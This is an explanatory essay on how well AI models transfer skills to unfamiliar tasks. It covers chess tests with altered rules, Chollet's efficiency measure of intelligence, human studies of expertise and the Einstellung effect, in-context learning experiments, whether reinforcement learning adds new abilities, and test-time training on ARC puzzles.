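Reasoning models checkmated an opponent that moved at random in 45% of their games on average, and other models did so in less than 1%. The other models lost 72% of their games because they repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction or move, and they rarely lost by checkmate. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at its medium reasoning setting. At its low setting, it reached a rating of about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average for Chess.com players.

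When two reasoning models no longer received a list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%, counting a draw as half a win. With only 30 games per setting, o4-mini's improvement may be due to chance, but the model clearly could play without the list. Its score also rose from 73% to 95% when it received the board in the same one-line text format that Pleiss and colleagues used. Some failures at chess therefore have more to do with how a model receives information than with its grasp of the rules. In *ChessArena* (2025), another set of games between language models, the models had more trouble without the list of legal moves.

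Models from late 2026 play far better chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, rates GPT-6 Astra at about 1,996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867 after only 11. With so few games, Claude Fable 5.2's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,640 to 2,100. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try and forfeits the game if that move is also illegal, so a model that often broke the rules would be unlikely to earn such a rating.

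Most of these games must have included positions that were new to the models. When Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong players, few of the positions around move 30 appeared in a database of 2.7 million master games. But positions from a normal game look much more like ordinary chess than positions with randomly scattered pieces do. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on scattered positions, so we don't know how often they would make illegal moves in them.

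### What puzzle scores can tell us

Chess puzzles are a popular test of language models, but a network can do well on them without any wider ability. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small networks called KinGPT, with 25 million weights, only on positions and their best moves. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions. On 300 new puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, it found a correct move in 82% of positions. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, found one in 28%.

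A version of KinGPT that also learned from some game positions scored 70% on 20 types of puzzle, against 54% for C1-4B, a chess-trained language model with 4 billion weights. The scores come from different samples of puzzles, because C1-4B's developers had not published their sample.

Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of a general understanding of chess, but they don't show how the larger models solve puzzles. KinGPT's test puzzles also came from the same collection as its training puzzles, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar boards.

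Another version of KinGPT was trained on games between different versions of Stockfish. It found a right move in only 2% of the puzzle positions and a legal one in 28%. This version trained on only 54,681 positions, 244 times fewer than the puzzle version, and went over each one about 12 times as often, so it may have memorised them. The result therefore doesn't show that games are worse than puzzles for learning the rules. Mészáros and colleagues' network also learned from games, but from far more positions, and it rarely makes illegal moves.

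Tang also tested whether outside software could make up for a model's weaknesses. RedPajama 3B, a language model without special chess training, got up to ten tries at each position while a checking program rejected bad moves and listed the legal ones. The model produced a legal move in 95% of positions, up from 19%, and found a right move in 21%, up from 1%. But it could get a legal move by copying one from the list. If only one of 40 legal moves were right, ten random picks would include it about 22% of the time. The model's own chess ability may therefore not have contributed to the improvement.

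### Working out hidden rules

In all the tests above, the models had seen the rules in training or received them in the prompt. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, instead tested whether models could work out the rules of chess-like games from a short record of play. Each game had eight types of piece. Four followed ordinary rules, such as moving diagonally, and four followed unusual ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The pieces' names did not show how they moved, and in one example a king moves like a knight.

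The researchers chose four rules from each of two lists of six, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 games. Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one of the unusual rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. About half of the reasoning models' mistakes in these games came from doing arithmetic where it made no sense.

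This is surprising, since reasoning helped in the other chess tests, but the comparison has several problems. It used different models, rather than the same models with and without reasoning, and at least two of the reasoning models were fairly small, with 32 billion weights. GPT-4o, one of the models compared, also judged whether the answers were right. Each piece might appear only three times in a game, which may not be enough to determine its rule. For example, if a piece ends up four squares to the right and one square up, it may have moved three squares straight and one diagonally, or any distance sideways and then one square up.

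Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that more reasoning first reduces a model's error and then increases it. The proof seems to be wrong. In the paper's simplest case, the expected error after N steps of reasoning can be written as

error = b × rᴺ + v × (1 − rᴺ)

where b is the error at the start, v depends on how noisy each step is, and r is between 0 and 1. As N grows, rᴺ shrinks towards zero, so the error moves steadily from b towards v. It either falls all the way or rises all the way, and never turns around.

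The experiments suggest that the problem was how the models reasoned, not reasoning itself. When the researchers gave the reasoning models a fixed sequence of steps, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on several of the unusual chess rules rose by 20% to 40%. The reasoning models then did better than the models without reasoning in most of the games.

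## What would count as transfer, and how well do people manage it?

Some of the results so far look like transfer, such as the network that learned Misère Hex unusually well after training on ordinary Hex, while others look like failures to transfer, such as GPT-4's trouble with chess when the knights and bishops are swapped. To judge these results, we need to decide what counts as transfer and find out how well people do in similar situations.

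### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a known task is poor evidence of how a system will cope with a new one, because developers can raise the score by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and handle a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it would play that game very well but be useless at any other.

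OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting access to it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore looked at how far a system can go beyond the situations it has already met, and distinguished four levels.

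| Level of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible continuation |
| Local | New cases from a known range, after many examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
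| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

Local generalisation roughly means doing well on new cases from the training distribution. In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning at this level and doubted that any AI system had reached the next one. Current language models are harder to place because they handle many requests that their developers never specifically planned for, but outsiders can't check how closely those requests resemble the training data.

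Chollet also wanted tests to use situations that are new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer knew what the puzzles looked like and could write a method for solving them into the program, so the developer had done the part that required intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, the formula is roughly

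score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks, gives more weight to the tasks we value more, and lowers the score of a learner that only sometimes reaches the required skill.

The other three quantities all refer to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of the information in that program that the learner has before practice. Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives during practice. If a learner needs the same lesson five times, the lesson counts each time, so the learner's experience can add up to more than 1.

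Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when we know the learner's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also works on the test, the difficulty is zero.

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose a learner has seen that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if the number is above zero", but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be a "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the simplest summary of the past, and that "intelligence is not curve-fitting".

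The example only partly supports that conclusion. Copying the nearest example is also a way of fitting data, and if −0.1 had been a "no", the short rule would have done better. The example mainly shows that the right inductive bias depends on the task.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose three learners all reach full skill, which we count as 1, at a new card game.

| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
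|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

Ana and Ben start with the same knowledge and end up equally good, but Ben needs three times as much experience, so Ana's score is two and a half times as high. Cleo already knows a very similar game and needs the least practice, yet has the lowest score. Cleo's knowledge adds to the bottom of the fraction and shrinks the top, because there is less to work out in a game that resembles one you know.

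### Is efficiency the right thing to measure?

Cleo's low score seems unfair if we want to know who is good at the game. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposite view to Chollet's. It counts a language model with fixed weights as intelligent in a domain if the model reliably gives correct answers there, even if the model can no longer learn. It treats speed of learning as a separate dimension.

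We can use Chollet's idea without settling what "intelligence" means. Cleo's knowledge is useful as long as new games resemble the old one, but Ana's result is better evidence of performance at a game unlike any that either of them knows.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition would make people less intelligent as they age. Chen also misreads the definition as assuming unlimited data, when in Chollet's formula using more data lowers a learner's score. Chen does make a good point about learning curves, which is that one student may be the first to master 90% of a subject while another overtakes on the last 10%. Chollet recommends comparing learners at a fixed level of skill, but choosing a different level could reverse the ranking.

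The mathematics also has a problem, which Gurevich (2024) pointed out in *On a measure of intelligence*: the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 unit of code and the whole solution takes 100, which gives a difficulty of 1/100. In a language where every program needs an extra million units, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Even if everyone agreed on one sensible language, no program could calculate these shortest lengths in general, or estimate them to within a fixed margin. Gurevich suggests treating the mathematics as inspiration. Chollet also admits that measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

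Novelty is also a matter of degree. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and the formula sets no threshold above which a task counts as new. A newly invented board game still has a board, turns and a winner. If a model plays it well, one observer can call that transfer and another can call it a small step from familiar games, even if they agree on all the facts. A more informative test makes the changes gradually larger and measures how quickly performance falls, as in the chess test with familiar, near and far positions.

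A test can also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet similarly argued that test designers should check whether success on their test predicts success on real tasks.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of transfer needs tasks unlike those in the training data. Chollet advises keeping the test tasks secret and avoiding any task for which developers can generate unlimited practice examples. Chollet's puzzle collection, ARC, includes 200 private tasks for this reason. When a company does not disclose its training data, outsiders can at best write new tasks after the model's training has ended, and even then the data may contain very similar ones. If a test changes the rules of a familiar task, the new rules must also make many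 of the old answers wrong.

Testers also have to confirm that the model understood the new rule. In the chess test with swapped knights and bishops, they did this by asking GPT-4 where those pieces started. Without such a check, a wrong answer might come from a misread instruction.

The test then needs a baseline, a comparable learner that starts from scratch. If both learners get the same practice on the new task, we can write

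transfer = score with earlier training − score without it

Measuring a drop in performance can't replace this comparison. Suppose a change of rules takes an expert from 90 points to 60 and a beginner from 40 to 35. The expert has lost six times as many points but is still 25 points ahead, so much of the old skill has probably carried over. Transfer can also be negative, as it was for the network that learned ordinary Hex after Diagonal Hex and lost every game to one trained from scratch.

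Most tests of large language models lack this baseline because it requires training a second model without the earlier material. GPT-4's poor score in the swapped-piece test shows that it applied its chess skill badly to the new rules, but not how a similar model that had never seen chess would have done. That model couldn't have done much worse, though, since GPT-4 did barely better than guessing.

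Finally, testers should report how much experience and computation each learner used. The network that moved from Hex to Misère Hex had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20. Only the last 20 hours matter if we already have the Hex network and are deciding whether to reuse it, but we have to count all 40 to compare how efficient the learners are. Examples in a prompt also count as experience, including the 16 worked sums that helped GPT-4 add in base 9.

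Chollet's main formula leaves out computation, although the paper mentions it as a possible addition, so a system that tests a billion candidate rules against three examples would score the same as one that finds the right rule immediately. Whether that matters depends on the use, but readers of the results should be able to tell the two apart.

### How do human experts cope with changed rules?

Human experts also have trouble when the rules change. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play modified versions of the game against a computer. According to the summary in *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), changes to the game's deep structure hurt experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance hurt novices more. For example, renaming the suits would change only the game's appearance, but a new rule about who plays first could ruin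 a familiar plan.

The experts still played the modified game better than the novices. By the baseline test, their experience seems to have transferred, even though they found the change harder than the novices did. We can't be sure, because nobody randomly assigned people to become bridge experts, and people who are good at bridge might do well at any new card game.

*Expertise as mental set* describes a similar problem outside games. It cites a 1991 experiment in which expert accountants and novices read about a new tax law that ruled out certain standard deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the law correctly.

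Bilalić and colleagues object to using the bridge experiment as evidence that experts are inflexible. They argue that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair point about expertise, but it makes the experiment more relevant to transfer, which is about what happens when people apply an old skill to a new task.

Even a few practice problems can produce this effect. In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people problems about measuring out water with jugs. The first five all had the same long solution. The next two could be solved that way or by a much shorter method, and more than 80% of people missed the shorter one. The problem after that could be solved only by the short method, and 64% failed it. In a control group that had skipped the first five problems, only 5% failed.

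After learning a method that worked on all five examples they had seen, Luchins's participants kept using it when it stopped working, much as a network does with a shortcut.

### Chess masters and the familiar solution

Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They used positions with two solutions, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution was the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king whose own pieces block its escape.

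In one version, described in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the players took an average of 37 seconds and then all insisted that the smothered mate was the fastest win, although there was a quicker checkmate in three moves. When the researchers showed them a board on which only the quicker mate worked, they found it easily. Some refused to believe that it had been available before.

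The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less it affected them, so the results don't support the idea that more expertise makes people more rigid, at least within their own game.

An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma measured how often a familiar solution keeps chess players from finding a better one. When a familiar but inferior solution was available, players found the best one only 11% of the time. In matched problems, where moving one piece had disabled the familiar solution, players found the best one 69% of the time. Each group had only six players, but the difference is very large.

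Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked chess players' eye movements to find out why a familiar idea can keep them from seeing a better one. Their first idea drew their attention to information that fitted it and away from the rest, even when the players believed they were looking for alternatives. This habit saves time in familiar positions, where the first idea is usually right.

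These experiments suggest a useful check for language models. The chess players could find the better solution, and failed only when a familiar one was also available. If a model fails at an altered version of a famous puzzle, testers could give it another problem that has the same solution as the altered version but doesn't resemble the famous puzzle. Success on the second problem would show that the model can do the required reasoning and that the resemblance misled it.

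### Missed analogies

People also often fail to use something they have just learned if the new problem looks different. Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a medical problem. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

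Before they saw the medical problem, participants read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. Those who got a hint to use the story tended to find the matching medical solution, but few did without the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* reports a replication in which people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

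People could apply the story once told to, so most of the difficulty was in noticing that it was relevant. In a 1983 follow-up, people who first read two different stories with the same solution made the connection on their own more reliably. A test of transfer in a language model should likewise report whether the prompt hinted at the right method, since a model that succeeds only with a hint has done only the easier part, which is applying the method.

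### Does training the mind improve it in general?

Many people hope that chess or memory exercises will make them better at thinking in general. That would be far transfer, which psychologists define as using a skill in an area that has little or nothing in common with the one where it was learned. Near transfer happens between similar areas, such as from one memory task to another.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of existing meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. It covered almost 22,000 participants in programmes that trained memory or taught chess, music or video games. It measured the benefit in standard deviations, so a benefit of 0.2 means that the training moved the average person up by a fifth of the usual spread between people.

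Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.3 standard deviations. The gain fell to 0.19 when Sala and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and used only studies with an active control group, which did some other demanding activity. Such a group is needed because people may improve simply by expecting to. The same corrections reduced the average benefit for far transfer to zero, whichever programme people had followed.

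In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet found a similar result for one commercial memory programme. Across 50 studies, Cogmed's effects on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics were close to zero.

*Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes these conclusions. It reanalyses an earlier meta-analysis of music training by two of the same researchers, and argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. After correcting this, it finds a significant benefit. Part of the dispute is therefore about which skills count as near to music.

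Evidence from Sala and colleagues shows that practising one activity does little for unrelated abilities. They call this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition", which goes too far, because their evidence doesn't rule out people learning a new activity quickly or using an old skill in a similar activity. People don't seem to get better at mathematics by learning chess, so we shouldn't expect a network to do so either.

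### What people do well

People can usually start playing a new card game after a few minutes of explanation. They may play badly at first, but they can mostly follow the rules, and if the group agrees to play the next round for the lowest score instead of the highest, they can change their plans at once. The bridge experts found the changed rules difficult, but they could still play the modified game and beat the novices.

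Chollet puts people at the level of extreme generalisation because they can adapt to very unfamiliar situations after little experience. A typical person can solve most ARC puzzles without practice, from about three examples each. The amateurs who beat OpenAI Five worked out how in days, and a strong amateur Go player learned to beat KataGo by studying another program's games.

But an adult who learns a card game in a few minutes has already played many games and knows about turns, scores and bluffing. Chollet adds that people seem to be born with some basic knowledge about objects, others who pursue goals, small numbers and space. If we count everything a language model read in training, a fair comparison would also count the adult's earlier learning and inborn knowledge. Chollet tried to avoid this problem by designing ARC to require only the inborn knowledge.

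People do much worse when this knowledge doesn't fit the task. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, probably because it resembles finding their way around. But when researchers asked for the longest route through the same points, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

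## How can a trained model take on a new task while it is being used?

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, however many new card games they explain to it. Its response to a new game therefore depends on those fixed weights and the text it is given, unless someone updates the weights or connects the model to software that can test its answers.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

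In-context learning means that a model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay the same. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will answer "dog". But its training data included plenty of French, so the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to do. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a transformer can learn something new this way, using a network trained from scratch on only number problems.

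Each problem had a hidden rule, which multiplied each number in a list by a fixed multiplier for its position and added the results. For lists of two numbers, the examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 mean that the multipliers are 3 and −2, so the answer for (2, 1) is 4. Garg and colleagues used lists of 20 numbers, for which 20 examples are enough to determine the rule exactly. They trained the network on 32 million random rules, and it learned to predict each answer from the examples before it.

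They then tested the network on new rules, with the error scaled so that always answering zero would score 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have been looking up a similar rule, because even the best match among the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2. The network worked out the new rule's multipliers from the prompt, using a method it had learned in training.

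That method was fairly general. When the numbers in the question had different signs from those in the examples, the error after 40 examples was only 0.004, so the network wasn't just copying the nearest example. But tripling all the numbers in the lists raised the error to 0.58. Tripling the answers would by itself multiply a squared error by nine, which explains only a small part of that increase. Least squares, the standard formula for this problem, works equally well for numbers of any size, but the network's method worked well only near the sizes it was trained on.

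Training on one kind of task can also make a network better at it than a general-purpose method. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples of a new tree, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for such problems. Unlike XGBoost, the transformer had already been trained on trees of exactly this size and type.

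### How many training tasks are enough?

A network trained on only a few rules can use the examples in a prompt to pick one of those rules instead of working out a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured when a transformer starts to work out new rules. They used similar hidden rules on lists of eight numbers, added random noise to the answers, and varied the number of different rules in training.

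Suppose a network has trained only on the rules y = 2x and y = 5x. The prompt now gives the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, which follow y = 3x, and asks about x = 4. The best strategy for the training data is to average the two known rules, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−total squared error / 2σ²)

where σ² measures the noise, 0.25 in this experiment. The squared errors are 5 for the first rule and 20 for the second, so the first gets practically all the weight and the answer is 8. A general method called ridge regression, which considers every possible multiplier, gives 11.4. The right answer is 12, and ridge regression falls slightly short because it allows for noise.

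With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved as if it were picking from the rules it already knew, and it did badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression, the general method. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, further training on the same rules moved the transformer closer to picking a known rule, and above it, closer to ridge regression.

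Picking among the known rules always gives the lowest possible training loss, so the networks that could handle new rules had fitted their training data slightly less well than they could have. The threshold depends on the set-up, and it rose when the lists or the network got larger. The new rules came from the same random source as the training rules, so the experiment tested new tasks of a familiar kind.

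In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a transformer on functions outside the family it was trained on. The training examples came from straight lines and from waves. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the model identified which kind of function it was and predicted the rest well. But when the points came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. The training data included many examples of each part but none of the combination, so this is a failure of compositional generalisation.

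The network also failed on waves of extreme frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples would have had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The network handled fairly rare frequencies but failed as they became rarer.

Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability. Their results support this for small transformers trained on curves, but it is much harder to tell which kinds of task a language model's training data covers. They tried to train a transformer that received numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but couldn't get it to learn.

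### Working through rules instead of recalling an answer

A language model can probably answer 7 × 8 from memory. A prompt could also define a new kind of sum, such as FWD(ad) + BACK(ef). Here the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6, and numbers are in base 7. FWD means the digits are read forwards, and BACK means they are read backwards.

The problem comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, and it is unlikely that any web page contained the answer before they invented it. A model can still reach it in small steps:

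1. "ad" is 0 × 7 + 3 = 3, so the first move is +3.
2. "ef" is 4 × 7 + 5 = 33, so the second move is −33.
3. The total is −30.
4. In base 7, 30 is 42, which the code writes as "ec". The answer is BACK(ec).

The model writes down each result and uses that text to produce the next step, so a problem can be new as a whole even though every step is familiar. The prompt supplies the rules and the model's own writing supplies the intermediate results, but the model must already have learned to convert between bases, subtract and follow instructions.

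Reasoning can also include search, in which the model tries something, checks it and tries again. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 45, a model might try 7 × 8 − 3, calculate that this is 53, and move on to (7 + 8) × 3. It can find a solution it wasn't given because it can check each attempt. But it will only find solutions that it is reasonably likely to try.

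### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Language models owe much of their skill at written reasoning to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which takes place before anyone uses the model. The model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In a common version, the size of each adjustment depends on

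(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the formula gives about +1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, it gives zero for every answer. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the problem, and this happens most often with the problems it most needs to learn from.

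This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that in its current form it mostly can't. They compared models before and after this training, giving each model up to k attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

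1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than the version trained by reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

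| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the share of problems solved, even when the model was given many attempts.

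Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. For example, if one operation reverses a string and another doubles each letter, doing both turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". The model could then handle combinations it had not practised, including combinations of more than two operations. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate operations. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had none of these effects.

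Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine operations only when the training problems included combinations. Training on single operations only made it better at those. Yuan and colleagues think the pattern Yue and colleagues reported appears only on tasks where the original model already does well given enough attempts.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new forms of solution, although some forms remained difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models did well on those skills but struggled to combine them, and in most settings they scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

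*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its model had learned the separate parts of a calculation, but reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. This may be because a model that has never joined two parts gets every three-part problem wrong, in which case the formula above gives it nothing to learn from.

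Wang and colleagues, who invented the FWD and BACK sums, suggest that new abilities can also appear when a model becomes more reliable at each step of a task. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If training raises the figure for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single-step sums and then tested the models on longer ones. Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight.

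Whether that is a new ability depends partly on what "ability" means. A model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would probably fail 128 times in a row, but it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. So Wang and colleagues' own example fits Yue and colleagues' view that training makes existing abilities more reliable. It also shows how much reliability matters, because a model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts is useless to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right.

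The evidence for new abilities would be stronger if, after further training, a model solved problems that the original model couldn't solve even with a huge number of attempts. *ProRL* reports that unusually long reinforcement learning produced strategies that the original model didn't find in many attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a small artificial language, where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. The original model in that study rarely solved the test problems, even with many more attempts.

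Two recent experiments suggest that the usual reinforcement learning adds less. Cai and colleagues found that it barely changed the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, which was on average 0.5 percentage points lower than for the original models. Their improved method raised that share by 9.8 points, but it also used a teacher model's solutions to some of the hardest problems, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

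In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 120 competition problems. Wherever the model and its trained version preferred different next tokens, at about 4% of positions, the researchers used the trained version's choice. Training had raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10% to 19.3%, and these substitutions recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just forcing the original model to begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35%.

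The original model could already write most of a good solution. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per answer, some of which may determine the approach. Zhang and colleagues found that the choices after the opening word contributed more than the word itself, and that simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at using what they have already learned. It can also teach them to combine familiar skills if they succeed at least occasionally during practice. Most of these experiments used small models, so we can't tell from them how much the leading models would improve with much longer training.

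### Training on the new task itself

A model's weights can change while it is being used. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on the new task's examples before using it to produce an answer.

A model can adapt to a new task by training briefly on the examples that come with it, as in this method for solving Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. If there are three pairs, the program hides the second grid of one pair and trains the model to fill it in, using the other two pairs as examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles. Rotating or mirroring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way produces eight versions of it, which makes 24 practice puzzles, and swapping colours produces many more. After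 a short round of training on these, the model predicts the answer for the new grid. The program then restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained a small set of additional weights for each puzzle. Accuracy was up to six times as high as without this step, and a language model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of ARC's public validation puzzles. The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests also relied on test-time training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

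After this training, the weights contain new information about the new puzzle's rule. But three pairs of grids are very little to learn from. Akyürek and colleagues had already trained their model on similar puzzles, and they found this earlier training important. The people who wrote the program also contributed their knowledge that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle.

CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, solves some ARC puzzles without any earlier training. Chollet and colleagues describe it as a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card before giving its answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC and 4% in the harder second version.

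CompressARC searches for the shortest description of the puzzle. For example, we could describe the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by a blank, by listing all the numbers. For a long sequence, "start at 2 and keep adding 2" is much shorter, and it also fills in the blank with 10. Similarly, the network learns to reproduce the puzzle's visible grids while training penalises it for storing too much information. A network that captures the hidden rule needs to store less than one that memorises every cell, and it can use the rule to produce the missing grid.

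CompressARC's score of 20% is not high, but it shows that a network can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without a huge training set. Its designers built in certain symmetries, so that changing a puzzle in particular ways changes the answer to match. The inductive bias of this design supplies much of what other systems learn from earlier data.

### Testing a guess and revising it

In a refinement loop, a model proposes a solution, software tests it, and the model uses the result to write a better one. Suppose a model has to find the rule behind 2 → 5, 3 → 10 and 4 → 17, and its first program multiplies by 3 and subtracts 1. The software reports that the program gives 8 for 3 instead of 10. The model then writes a program that squares the number and adds 1, which gives 5, 10 and 17. Since this program passes every test, the software runs it on the new input, 5, and gets 26.

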